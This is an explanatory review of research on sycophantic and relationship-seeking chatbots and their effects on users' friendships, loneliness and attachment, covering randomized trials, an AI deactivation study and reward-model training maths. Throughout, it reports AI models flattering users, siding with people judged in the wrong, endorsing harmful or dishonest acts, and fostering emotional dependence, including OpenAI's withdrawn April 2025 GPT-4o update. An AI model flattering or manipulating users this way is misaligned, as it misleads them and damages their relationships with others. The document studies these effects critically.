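The fourth study followed 1,364 adults, chosen to match the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their reasoning, or no AI. Those with an AI had four conversations a week about personal matters. The sycophantic and neutral groups compared as follows:

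| What participants reported | Sycophantic group, compared with neutral | Size of difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | Higher | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Lower | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | About the same | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | About the same | 0.08 | No |
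| Intellectual humility | About the same | 0.01 | No |

On a seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The same difference would arise if about one person in five had answered one point lower.

Participants felt more understood by the AI as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. A chatbot may therefore come to seem like a good listener simply because someone keeps talking to it.

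A raised comparison level would explain why satisfaction fell but time together did not. But if friends had come to seem less understanding by comparison with the AI, participants should also have felt less understood by other people, and the trial did not clearly show this. The estimate was in the direction of feeling less understood, and with about 340 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect as large as the one on satisfaction.

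### Other reasons for lower satisfaction

Ibrahim and colleagues base their case for comparison mainly on a mediation analysis. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The narrower gap accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 41%. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the difference on its own, so the researchers concluded that what mattered was how close the AI came to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

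If the gap is one rating minus the other, however, this result could appear without anyone making a comparison:

gap = understood by people − understood by the AI

A sycophantic AI changes how understood people feel by the AI. Satisfaction with one's social life probably depends on how understood people feel by their friends, because those who feel understood tend to enjoy their friends' company. The gap between these two measures will therefore be related to both the type of AI and satisfaction, even if nobody holds their friends to the AI's standard. The fall in satisfaction would still be real, but the analysis would not have explained it.

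Participants may instead have had worse encounters with people. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice than the other versions, with less concern for others, and participants were more inclined to follow it. The suggested topics included ending a friendship and refusing to help someone. Someone who follows advice to refuse a friend may well enjoy that friend's company less afterward, even if their expectations of people haven't changed.

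Another possible explanation is that talking to the AI made participants think worse of the people they had complained about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This makes resentment a less likely explanation, although it might still develop over twelve conversations.

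Researchers could directly test whether standards had risen by ending such a trial with a conversation between each participant and the same trained listener, who would not know which AI the participant had used. If users of the sycophantic AI found the listener less understanding than other participants did, their standards would have risen. If they found the listener just as understanding, the fall in satisfaction would need another explanation.

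### How strong the evidence is

Ibrahim and colleagues named four main outcomes before collecting data, and only one of them, the inclination to ask the AI rather than friends and family, clearly changed. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. They had planned to look at it, so they did not choose it after seeing the results, but it deserves less confidence than a main outcome. The trial was barely large enough to detect effects of this size, so the true effects may be smaller than reported.

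The researchers based the suggested topics on questionable actions, such as neglecting sleep, because agreeing with those does the most harm. Most people use an assistant that falls somewhere between the sycophantic AI and the neutral one, which had its affirming language removed, so switching to an impartial assistant would probably change their satisfaction by less than 0.19 points.

The sycophantic AI may not have lowered anyone's satisfaction. The neutral AI may have raised it instead, for example by helping people see a friend's point of view. The team can't use the group without AI to check this, because its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the team tracked satisfaction in the weekly ones.

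A three-week trial also can't show whether the effect would grow. Users might get used to flattery and stop noticing it, or they might drift a little further from their friends each month. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems, which is true if the effects last. The trial is reasonable evidence that people end up slightly less satisfied with their social lives after using an agreeable AI than after using an impartial one, but weaker evidence that this happens because their standards have risen.

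People may choose the agreeable version anyway. In the fifth study, 500 people talked with each of the three AIs, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the choices reflected first impressions, much like the ratings developers use to train their models.

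### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

An AI that agrees with one person in a quarrel also affects the other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

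On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans, appears to be the average of this number and two others, which would make it a difference in percentage points. People endorsed the action in 39% of the ordinary requests, so the models would have done so in about 87%. If the 48% were a relative increase, the models' rate would be only about 58%.

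The people in this comparison were strangers. According to Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that people flatter each other too, so online verdicts may be a poor guide to ordinary life. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often treat AI as a neutral source. They accepted that friends might agree with the user more or less often than strangers do. The woman's friend might well take her side against her sister, so the study can't show how much more agreeable a chatbot is than he would be.

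Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of this agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The endorsing model sided with users about as often as leading commercial systems do. After eight turns, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, try to improve matters or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

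These experiments had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The woman would probably be more willing to ring her sister after talking to a critical chatbot than to a flattering one, but flattery might not make her any less willing than if she had talked to nobody.

The lack of a neutral version may also be why Cheng and colleagues found a clear effect on people's view of a conflict while the additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found none. The two teams also asked different questions, and the woman can become surer that she behaved well without blaming her sister more.

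The content of the replies mattered more than their style. A warm, humanlike style made no clear difference to people's willingness to repair a conflict, and neither did telling them a human had written the reply. A friend who always agreed would presumably have much the same influence. But sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a friend who knows that person is more likely to bring it up.

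Users had trouble noticing the flattery. The models seldom told people outright that they were right, and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language, according to Stanford University (2026). When a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

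Warning people about the flattery does not seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the AI, but it did not make them feel less understood or more willing to make peace. If feeling understood by a chatbot is what leads people to expect more of their friends, knowing that it flatters everyone may not prevent this.

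### Imagined chatbots

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, published in *Psychology & Marketing* in 2026. The researchers asked 167 university students to read about an interaction with a chatbot and imagine themselves in it. Some read about a chatbot that used empathetic language and emoticons, and others about one that gave standard, robotic replies. Students who imagined the empathetic chatbot reported better psychological wellbeing but lower social wellbeing, which covers the quality of face-to-face relationships. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both effects.

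In a second experiment, with 350 students, both effects were stronger among those who watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real room.

The students only read scenarios, so they could report how they expected to feel about other people but not actual changes in their friendships. Such expectations may be wrong. In the 15-minute trials of the chatbot Jessie, people ended up less lonely than they had predicted. Imagined situations can also exaggerate effects. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine being in a conflict, sycophantic replies reduced their willingness to repair it by 21% to 28%, compared with 10% among people discussing a conflict of their own.

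The scenario experiments are therefore better evidence of what students believe about charming chatbots than of what the chatbots do. Gupta and colleagues also collected online comments from Replika users, one of whom wrote of having hardly any time left to meet friends. That comment concerns real friendships, but such comments don't show how common the problem is, and the three-week trial found no reduction in time spent with others.

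### Whether friction is worth keeping

Social friction is the disagreement, misunderstanding and effort that arise between people who are not perfectly attuned to each other. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defended it in her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), which discusses Cheng's study. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She worries that people who get distorted feedback from AI will gradually lose their sense of how to deal with others. When the friend asks the woman whether she was fair to her sister, the woman may be annoyed, but she learns how her behaviour looks to someone else.

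Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue in *Against frictionless AI* that the effort of a friendship is part of what makes it last. Friends have to compromise, listen when they would rather talk and turn up when it is inconvenient, and doing so builds a shared history. The three psychologists say friction helps only up to a point. They describe an inverted U, in which moderate effort makes an activity more meaningful and too much overwhelms people. This curve comes from research on effort and meaning in general, so applying it to friendship is a plausible analogy rather than a finding.

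Zohar and colleagues also ask whether their argument would count against washing machines, which remove effort that hardly anyone misses. They answer that washing machines remove tedious work that teaches people little, while AI also removes effort that does them good. This distinction only helps if people can tell the two kinds of effort apart, which is hard in relationships. A partner who points out that you were unkind and a partner who never listens both cause friction, and only the first is likely to teach you much. The researchers accept that an AI companion can be a real comfort to an isolated widow of 85, who has less to lose from missing such lessons than a teenager still learning how to make friends.

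Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed had learned little from friction in relationships except to put up with it. One man, whose former girlfriend had not liked him talking to anyone, was confused at first when his AI companion encouraged him to live his own life. A woman whose ex-boyfriend never listened said the chatbot's attention had changed what she looked for in a partner. Relationships like these can set a person's comparison level (what they expect from a relationship) too low, and raising it benefits them.

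Others in the same study came to want things that no partner should have to provide. One man wished for a girlfriend who was "a little more obedient", like the companion he had designed. Another treated the chatbot Grok as a model of perfection and noticed people's faults more quickly by comparison. A woman had lost interest in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim" of her AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker spoke to only 16 people, all of whom had been romantically involved with an AI, so these accounts can't show which outcome is more common.

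Teenagers' accounts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) are similarly mixed. One teenager wrote that a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another had practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to confess to a crush.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described a change in how she supported other people, which the trials did not measure. After months of having a chatbot validate her feelings, she found it difficult to comfort anyone else. But she had grown up in a family that lashed out when frustrated, and she said the chatbot had made her more patient when other people got angry. A questionnaire on social skills might have shown no change, because she had become more patient but worse at comforting people.

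Satisfaction scores don't distinguish reasonable expectations from unreasonable ones. A woman may rate her relationship lower because she now expects her boyfriend to listen or because she now expects him to obey. Only the second expectation is unreasonable, so researchers who find a fall in satisfaction should also ask people what they have become dissatisfied with.

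## What happens when people lose access to AI

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether AI displaces contact with other people. They ran it between May and July 2026 with 625 American ChatGPT users, randomly assigning 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones.

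### Two weeks without an assistant

The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. If the groups began equally lonely and we picked one person at random from each, the person from the fourteen-day group would end up less lonely about 53% of the time.

| Outcome | Fourteen-day group compared with one-day group (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
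|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general well-being did not change significantly either.

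The average difference in time spent socialising could be due to chance, but the difference grew significantly over the two weeks, by about 0.024 standard deviations a day. At that rate, it rose from close to zero to nearly 0.3. Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that time spent socialising rose significantly, which is true only of this growth, not of the average difference. The difference may have grown because people need a few days to work out whom else to ask for help, or to arrange to see them. The trial of sycophantic AI found no difference in time spent with others, but both groups had an AI to talk to.

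AI could also help friendships by speeding up work and leaving more time for friends. In that case, people without AI should have worked longer and socialised less. They did neither, although they may have got less done or put off some tasks.

Participants knew how long they had to give up AI, and could earn a bonus of $80 for fourteen days or $5.71 for one. Someone who has given up a useful tool for two weeks may want to feel that the sacrifice did some good. But about a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days used AI at some point during them, which probably made the measured effects smaller. OpenAI funded the payments through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

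The result from two weeks later is harder to interpret. Only 442 people answered that survey, and the margin of error is wide enough that loneliness may not have fallen any further. Participants were free to use AI again by then, and the available ChatGPT records showed no clear difference in use between the groups. If the effect is real, something must have kept it going, such as a friendship revived during the trial.

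### Small requests

Few participants relied on ChatGPT for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. A fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what happens when someone gives up an AI companion, but it suggests that AI can reduce contact between people even when they use it only for practical tasks.

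Some participants described going back to asking people for small favours, which Blau saw as a source of trust. They asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues, where they would normally have asked an AI. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the fourteen-day group's written comments by topic, only 7.7%, or about 20 people, described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking more contact with others generally, and 42.3% had noticed little or no change in their social lives.

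Brief contact of this kind seems to matter. Sandstrom and Dunn (2014), in *Social Interactions and Well-Being*, found that students felt happier and had a stronger sense of belonging on days when they interacted with more classmates than usual. The two psychologists then had more than 50 people count all their daily conversations for six days using two clickers, one for people close to them and the other for strangers, acquaintances and colleagues they rarely worked with (Michigan Public, 2023). Contact with these weaker ties was again associated with well-being.

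People may talk to more classmates when they are already in a good mood. Sandstrom also studied people who smiled at a barista, made eye contact and had a brief conversation, according to the University of Cambridge. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even minimal contact can improve mood and a sense of belonging. Their own findings only partly agree, because their participants had more contact and felt less lonely, but their mood did not improve.

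Weaker ties may also lead to closer ones, as Blau's theory implies. In *The Strength of Weaker Ties* (Fiori, Huxhold and colleagues, 2019), a study of 802 Americans aged 40 and over, people with more weak ties tended to have more close ties over time. The number of weak ties also predicted changes in mood better than the number of close ties did. Sociable people probably have more of both, so this doesn't show that acquaintances become friends. But if acquaintances sometimes do become friends, a two-week trial would miss most of the harm from losing small requests.

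### Would less screen time do the same?

Giving up ChatGPT also reduces screen time, and that alone might get people out to see their friends. Of the comments from the fourteen-day group, 9.2% were about having better social interactions because of free time or fewer distractions. Slightly fewer were about turning to people instead of AI.

Trials with other technologies can help separate these explanations. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This cut their Facebook use by about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family (0.16 standard deviations), but also more watching television alone (0.17) and doing other things alone away from screens (0.25). They became slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives, but the fall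 in their loneliness (0.03) was not statistically significant.

The Facebook results don't rule out free time as the explanation. An hour a day is four times the minimum ChatGPT use that Zhao and colleagues required, so extra free time should probably have reduced loneliness among the Facebook users too. But Allcott and colleagues report a margin of error of about 0.09 for loneliness, so giving up Facebook may have reduced it by as much as giving up AI did. Facebook also keeps people in touch with their friends, and losing that contact could have cancelled out some of the benefit of having more time.

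A trial of blocking the internet on smartphones gives more support to the screen-time explanation. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 people to do this for two weeks while keeping calls and texts. In the group that went first, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. People spent more time on offline activities, including seeing others in person, and felt more socially connected. The researchers measured these gains by comparing people before and after the block, so some might have happened without it. Only 119 people kept the block on for at least ten days.

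So less screen time can probably bring people together even if they don't change whom they ask for help. Two details of the ChatGPT trial suggest that this doesn't fully explain its results. First, people who gave up Facebook or mobile internet became happier, while people who gave up AI became less lonely but no happier. Second, if extra free time were the cause, people who had spent the most time on AI each day should have benefited most, but those who had had ChatGPT accounts the longest did instead.

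Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Someone who has used ChatGPT since 2022 may have stopped asking colleagues quick questions long ago, even if she spends only 15 minutes a day on it. Minutes are a poor measure of how often people ask AI such questions, because a request for a recipe, for example, takes almost no time. Early users may also differ from later ones in other ways, such as being more comfortable asking strangers for help once the AI is gone.

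In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also estimated how far changes in people's social lives after one week explained their loneliness at the end. More time socialising accounted for a reduction in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for 0.054. The analysis can't rule out that people socialised more because they already felt less lonely.

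A stronger test would block ChatGPT for some people and, for others, a video or news site that takes up as much of their time. If only the people without ChatGPT saw friends and family or other people more often, the extra free time could not be the reason.

### Losing a companion

The people in these trials agreed to stop and knew when they could start again, but users of companion apps have lost access without being given a choice. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". People wrote on Reddit of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before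 February have their old companions back.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the update. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and in 40 of them users linked their sadness to losing the Replika they had known. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so these results may partly reflect upset users posting more often.

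Users of general-purpose assistants can react in the same way. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in which De Freitas's team compared the Replika change with OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

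The 2024 paper also includes an experiment, which gives better evidence of cause but relies on an imagined event. The researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated how much they would mourn it at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. The rating for a cold companion was lower, at 39, if the company offered to restore the old version.

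These findings leave little doubt that some users are attached to their companions. Refund requests rose after the Replika change, as they might when any product gets worse, but some users also mourned, which people don't usually do over a worse product. In Rusbult's terms, they had invested time, secrets and shared memories in a relationship that a company could take away overnight.

We can't tell from users' grief whether they had invested less in people. In another survey in the 2024 paper, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion less than a pet (64 versus 75). A man who grieves for his dog hasn't necessarily neglected his friends, and may have spent time with them while walking it.

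In a survey of 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, respondents felt closer on average to Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close relative. This seems to be stronger evidence of displacement, but they also felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to the apps and brands they used, and this distance from people may have come before Replika. De Freitas told Boles that the team doesn't know how much such differences, including having fewer offline friends, explain the grief.

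Finding out whom people turn to after losing an AI companion would be more informative. Character.AI created a good opportunity to study this when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025. Researchers could have asked 17-year-old users, who lost their companions, and 18-year-old users, who kept theirs, how often they confided in friends, and compared the answers.

Some users turn to another AI. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Banks collected accounts from 58 users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Zhao and colleagues closed off this option by blocking dozens of AI services at once. Losing one companion may therefore do much less to send people back to their friends than losing access to AI altogether.

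Do and colleagues also measured distress in Reddit posts around 19 events in which a company removed, restricted or changed an AI that people used for companionship. In a typical case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. Suicidal language rose by an estimated 12%, but the range of plausible values includes no change. Loneliness did not clearly rise overall. It rose more when the change took away something that had sustained the relationship, such as intimate conversation or the companion itself, and when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to save their chats.

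This seems to conflict with the ChatGPT trial, in which losing AI made people less lonely. But most people in the trial had lost a tool rather than a companion, and they reported on their own lives instead of posting on a forum about what they had lost. The extra loneliness among users who got no help from the company also faded over the following days. Some may have called a friend, found a new companion or stopped posting.

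## What training for user satisfaction leaves out

When Replika and ChatGPT changed, many users mourned the way the old versions had talked to them. Training for user satisfaction partly shaped how those versions talked. If users like replies that make their friends seem less necessary or less appealing, this training could make such replies more common without anyone at the company intending it.

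### From a rating to a reply

Suppose the woman's friend has cancelled dinner twice, and she complains about him to a chatbot. It could just say that she has every right to be hurt, or it could add that he may be having a hard time and suggest she ask him about it.

A developer shows raters pairs of replies like these and asks which they prefer. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

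probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Under this formula, equal scores mean raters split evenly between the two replies. If 60% prefer the purely affirming reply, its score must be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

Next, the developer adjusts the chatbot towards replies with higher scores. Chasing the score alone could ruin the chatbot, because reward models make mistakes and give some bad replies high scores. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a number called β sets the weight of that penalty. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives:

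odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(score gap / β)

Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training, and β is 0.1, the value Kirk and colleagues chose for a related method. After training, the odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the purely affirming reply 98% of the time, although two in five raters preferred the other one.

| Illustrative case | Score gap | β | Affirming reply after training |
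|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty for drifting | 0.405 | 1 | 60% |
| Light penalty | 0.405 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Light penalty, minus 0.3 for later social cost | 0.105 | 0.1 | 74% |
| Light penalty, minus 0.5 for later social cost | −0.095 | 0.1 | 28% |

With β at 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. With β at 0.1, training raises their odds to the tenth power, so the chatbot almost always gives the reply the majority preferred. Even if only 52% of raters preferred the affirming reply, the chatbot would give it 69% of the time.

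Now suppose the affirming reply damages the friendship over the following months, and someone could measure this damage as 0.5 on the same scale. With the damage subtracted, the chatbot gives the affirming reply only 28% of the time. The damage doesn't have to be large to have this effect, since raters who took it into account would still be split almost evenly, 48% to 52%.

In actual training, developers combine several kinds of score and usually stop before reaching the best trade-off, and the reward model has to score conversations unlike any that people rated. So 98% is not an estimate for any real chatbot, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

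### Four things the rating omits

Raters judge a reply before anyone can know how it will affect the user's relationships. A woman who talks to an AI companion about a friend can tell whether the reply comforts her, but not whether she and her friend will be on good terms months later. A paid rater who has never met either of them is even less able to predict that.

If an AI companion's reply encourages a user to send a friend a cold message, the friend bears much of the harm, but he can't rate a conversation he never saw. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. Even a perfect measure of the user's satisfaction, now or later, would leave it out.

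The reply that suggests asking how he is could lead her to spend an evening listening to him. That would give her practice in supporting someone, but neither reply earns points for that practice. Developers could not easily add such points, because researchers have hardly measured the support that chatbot users give to others.

The rating also compares one AI reply with another, not with what she would otherwise have done. Both replies may be better than brooding alone, or worse than ringing her sister. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found that 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. It acknowledged that transcripts can't show whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

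### An update that users liked

The best-documented case of training that gave too much weight to users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether replies are correct, safe and in line with its written guidelines. The update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

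OpenAI then tested the update partly by giving it to a small group of users, who responded well. Automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' approval and released the update. It had relied on short-term approval both to train the model and to check the training, so the check was poorly suited to catching the mistake.

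OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company also thought ChatGPT's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases. It reported nothing about users' friendships. OpenAI had been blunter about the cause in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

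User feedback also helped expose the problem, because this flattery was easy to notice. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday had seen enough to intervene. A model that made people slightly less inclined to call their friends would probably not draw complaints, because each reply would seem reasonable.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

In December 2025, Kirk and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, published trials that tracked how much people liked a chatbot beyond their first impression. They studied relationship-seeking AI, a model that acts as if it wants a bond with the user. It jokes, claims to have feelings and past experiences, gradually reveals things about itself, and appears invested in the user.

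As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the output of one layer. They found the pattern using thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and the other distant. Adding it made Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, more relationship-seeking, and adding half of it had a weaker effect. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. In simulated conversations, the steered model kept its assigned manner when a user asked it to act more like a friend or a tool, whereas models following written instructions often changed their manner as asked.

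In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal and emotional matters or to debate UK policy, and gave about half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 adults had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

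| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
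| Emotional health after four weeks | No clear difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

Raters who compare two replies are much like these participants on their first day, when the relationship-seeking AI had its largest advantage. About half of the later decline in that advantage came from people tiring of that AI, and the rest came from people growing to like the distant versions, which a developer relying on first impressions might have discarded.

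People found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging as the weeks passed, but they grew sadder each week when the conversations ended, so they liked it less without wanting it less. This sadness, which the researchers call separation distress, increased in every group by an average of about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking AI. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether and so may have been answering a slightly different question. But that would apply to every group, so it doesn't explain why the relationship-seeking AI had a larger effect.

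The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, participants could leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. In all, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. Goodbye rates did not clearly differ between the relationship-seeking and distant versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

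To see how many individuals were affected, the researchers counted those who liked the AI less over time but felt sadder about parting from it. This described 23% of participants. They then calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people would have to use one version rather than another for one more person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected in one group − share affected in the other)

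The number was 23 for relationship-seeking AI compared with distant AI, or about four extra people in every hundred. It was 11, or about nine extra in every hundred, for people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking AI compared with those who discussed policy with a distant one.

"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the count depended only on whether each person's liking and sadness went up or down. Someone who came to like the AI slightly less and was slightly sad to stop would qualify. People also liked relationship-seeking AI more at the start, which left more room for their liking to fall. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but the trial didn't follow people long enough to find out.

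Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI had no measurable benefit to health. People were in a slightly better mood right after talking to it, but this advantage shrank over the month. The measure of social health used the UCLA loneliness scale and the Lubben social network scale, which can miss a drop in calls to friends. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.10, so the relationship-seeking versions did little or no more harm on this measure than the distant ones.

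People who discussed emotional matters with the AI ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The first group did about as well as people who had used the AI only once, while the policy debaters did better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations with AI may do no direct harm but take up time people could have spent on something more useful. This is plausible, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session study or the four-week one.

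Liking and attachment both peaked at half the maximum dose of relationship-seeking behavior, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. Training on ratings would therefore tend to produce a moderately friendly AI, which is also the kind people became most attached to. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was more than halfway to that peak, and scores had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

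The trials by Kirk and colleagues give good evidence that ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking AI later, and don't capture the attachment that grows in the meantime. The trials don't establish that training on ratings made commercial chatbots friendlier, because the researchers steered their model directly instead of training it that way.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

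Some psychologists doubt that words like "attachment" fit what researchers have measured. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, including the survey of student Replika users. The review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo and published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, concluded that the studies did not provide evidence of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction.

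In classic attachment theory, someone attached to a person wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when they part. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at parting directly and asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is close to turning to it in distress. But they didn't test whether the AI gave anyone the confidence to try new things, so even their results don't meet the full definition.

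To be addicted, a person has to lose control over a habit, let it crowd out other parts of life or continue it despite real harm. Using a chatbot for reassurance every night doesn't meet that definition by itself.

The review is a useful caution against loose language, but it can't show that people never become attached or addicted to AI. It covered a small and admittedly incomplete set of studies from 2010 to 2025, some of them about robots that have little in common with current chatbots. The original search logs had also been lost, so it is hard for others to check how the team found the studies.

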